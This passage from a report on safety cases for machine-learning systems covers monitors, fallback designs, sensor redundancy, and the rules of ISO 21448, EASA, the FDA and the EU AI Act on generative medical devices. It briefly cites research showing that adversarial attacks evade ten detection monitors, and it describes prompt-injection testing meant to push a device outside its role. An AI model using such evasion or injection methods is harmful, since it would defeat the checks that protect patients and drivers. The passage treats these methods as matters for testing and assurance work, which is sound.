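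These studies measure whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images, but the safety case must show that it flags misreadings. A network can read an unfamiliar sign correctly and misread one that looks ordinary. The developer should therefore run the monitor on recorded misreadings and report the share it flags, along with the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

Monitors do much worse under attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting crafted perturbations and defeated all ten with attacks designed to evade them. Unless testers have attacked the network and its monitor together, the safety case should assume that the monitor catches no attacks.

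### Independent sensors, simple fallbacks and restricted use

An alarm helps only if the car has a safe response to it. For speed limits, a few lines of ordinary code provide one by making the car obey the lower of two limits, the one on the map and the one the camera reads. The car then never drives faster than the map allows, whatever the camera reads, and the developer can prove this without analysing the network.

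Under this rule, a fake 20 sign or an outdated map can slow the car down unnecessarily. The rule can also let the car speed through roadworks. If workers have lowered the limit from 50 to 30, and a sticker makes the temporary sign read 80, the car drives at 50.

Medical software can use a similar design. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the engineering and regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a deterministic protocol inside the device limits what the model can affect.

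No map shows where pedestrians are, so the second safeguard has to be another sensor, such as radar. The earlier hazard analysis assumed that this sensor catches 99% of the camera's failures. To support that figure, the developer needs about 300 encounters in which the camera failed, and the radar must have caught all of those failures. If the camera fails in 1 of 100 encounters, collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 encounters, which should include some in fog and spray.

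Restricting the operating conditions often takes less work than testing a component in all of them. If nobody has tested the camera in snow, the developer can limit automated driving to days without snow. This works only if the car can detect snow reliably. If another ML component detects the snow, the safety case must include evidence that it is reliable too.

After release, the developer can look for misreadings by having each car report every sign where the map and the camera reading differ. The cars also count the signs they pass, so the developer can calculate a discrepancy rate, which is seldom possible from public incident reports. The safety case should state in advance what would reopen it, for instance more than one discrepancy per 1,000 approaches in any month.

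### What the standards and laws require

None of the main rules sets a minimum robust accuracy, a maximum gap between groups or a maximum hallucination rate. They mostly specify what the developer must consider and document.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, the gap that Salay and colleagues saw in ISO 26262. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and set a criterion for acceptable risk. The standard describes several ways to derive that criterion. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for learned components, including a written assurance argument. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to run a management system that checks whether software updates affect a vehicle's approval.

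Aviation sets a numerical target for whole systems. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n formula, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so aviation authorities also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has been extending this approach to machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform in service than in tests, and lets the applicant choose how to calculate it. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications.

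In the US, the FDA lets manufacturers get approval for planned updates in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's "predetermined change control plan" should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks. A plan for the X-ray tool might allow retraining on images from new portable machines if the new version still meets the 30-minute requirement for collapsed lungs in every group. The manufacturer then needs no new submission to release a version that passes. The manufacturer proposes the pass marks, and the FDA reviews them.

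Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as threats but does not specify an attack method, attack budget or minimum score. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. A system that keeps learning after release needs no new assessment for changes that the provider described in the original assessment.

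The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under separate EU laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

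| Rule | Robustness | Bias | False output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Natural conditions such as glare; deliberate attacks are out of scope | Tests across the operating conditions | Missed or phantom objects, if they can cause a hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements that the developer derives from the vehicle's hazards | Analysis of datasets for gaps that affect safety | Wrong outputs, traced to their effects on the vehicle |
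| EASA concept paper | Stability of the trained model, and tests in unusual conditions | Complete and representative data | Little on generated text |
| FDA update guidance | New tests after every planned change | Representative data for retraining and testing | No separate rule |
| EU AI Act | Resilience to errors and attacks; backup systems are one option | Article 10 requires checks of the data for bias | General accuracy duty, with no rule on hallucination |

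### The FDA's consultation on generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency would rate each function's risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In one example that Innolitics describes, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act on their own.

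The manufacturer would first test the finished device on up to ten elements, several of which match the weaknesses in the running examples. Testers would try to push the device outside its permitted role with prompt injection. They would also repeat and rephrase questions to see whether the answers change, and compare results across accents, dialects and demographic groups. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. The manufacturer might then confirm the results in a clinical setting by one of five methods, ranging from a test on old patient data, through a trial in which staff never see the outputs, to a prospective study.

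The FDA paper names many methods but sets no pass marks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA paper doesn't state how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Manufacturers are supposed to derive acceptance criteria from a device's design requirements, but the FDA paper doesn't explain how to write such requirements for software whose output varies, which is again the problem of the missing specification.

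The FDA borrowed the idea of testing "competency" from medical training. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency's reasoning that nobody examines doctors on every scenario they may encounter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that the word implies a general, human-like ability, and asks for tests of the specific tasks a device performs. The objection is sound, because a doctor who can convert one dose correctly can usually convert the next, but a language model may fail when someone rewords the question.

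The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade-off because a study before release covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. The firm makes its money bringing such devices to market, and it openly says that the change would save manufacturers money. Lenz reports that the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

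After 300 consultations without a serious error, the tool's true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, patients would be exposed to about 100 serious errors if the tool handled 10,000 consultations in its first month. Clinicians reviewing a random 1% of its outputs would expect to see one of them. Monitoring can replace testing before release only if it covers enough cases to find errors quickly and someone has the power to stop the tool.

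Updates are harder to control when the manufacturer rents its language model, since the supplier may change the model without notice. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible remedies. A developer could fix the model version by contract and rerun a standard set of recorded consultations every night to detect unannounced changes. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise a model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

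There is little regulated experience with such devices. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance unless its device was not yet on sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that two tools that draft chest X-ray reports have received a designation that speeds up FDA review. This designation does not permit their sale.

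### Who answers for a generative device

The consultation drew hundreds of comments, and many of those from doctors and hospitals were about who should be held responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Hospitals have also argued that manufacturers should monitor the tools after release because many hospitals lack the staff to do so, according to MedTech Dive.

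The discussion paper leaves the manufacturer responsible for producing evidence that a device is safe. Courts and other laws separately decide who is liable when a patient is harmed. The American Medical Association wants limits on doctors' liability for errors made by AI. In 2024 its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, commented on a new federal rule against discrimination in health care. Law360 quotes him as saying that if an algorithm discriminates against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". "Solely" is an overstatement, because the rule also covered hospitals and insurers that receive federal money, but it placed no comparable duty on the developer.

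Industry groups want the FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices. A comment quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* proposes basing oversight on risk and counting human involvement as reducing that risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable because a draft that a doctor corrects is less dangerous than an order that software carries out. Doctors also decide when to use a tool, and they can misuse one that works well.

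But if a manufacturer's safety case relies on the doctor's review, that review needs evidence like any other safeguard. Most doctors in the experiment with AI-drafted replies did not deal adequately with the errors, so a manufacturer should have to measure what share of errors doctors catch when using its own product, and reduce the model's error rate if they miss too many.

Some of the work can only be done locally. The developer can compare error rates across many hospitals and change the software, but the hospital knows which accents its patients have and which machines it uses, and of the three, only the doctor was in the room with the patient. RAPS reports that members of an FDA advisory panel disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and that one member, Peter Elkin, thought local governance was probably more important than national rules. But a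 small hospital without a data team can do little of this governance. A contract could require the manufacturer to supply the test set and the software for running it, and require the hospital to run the software on its own recordings and report the errors to the manufacturer.
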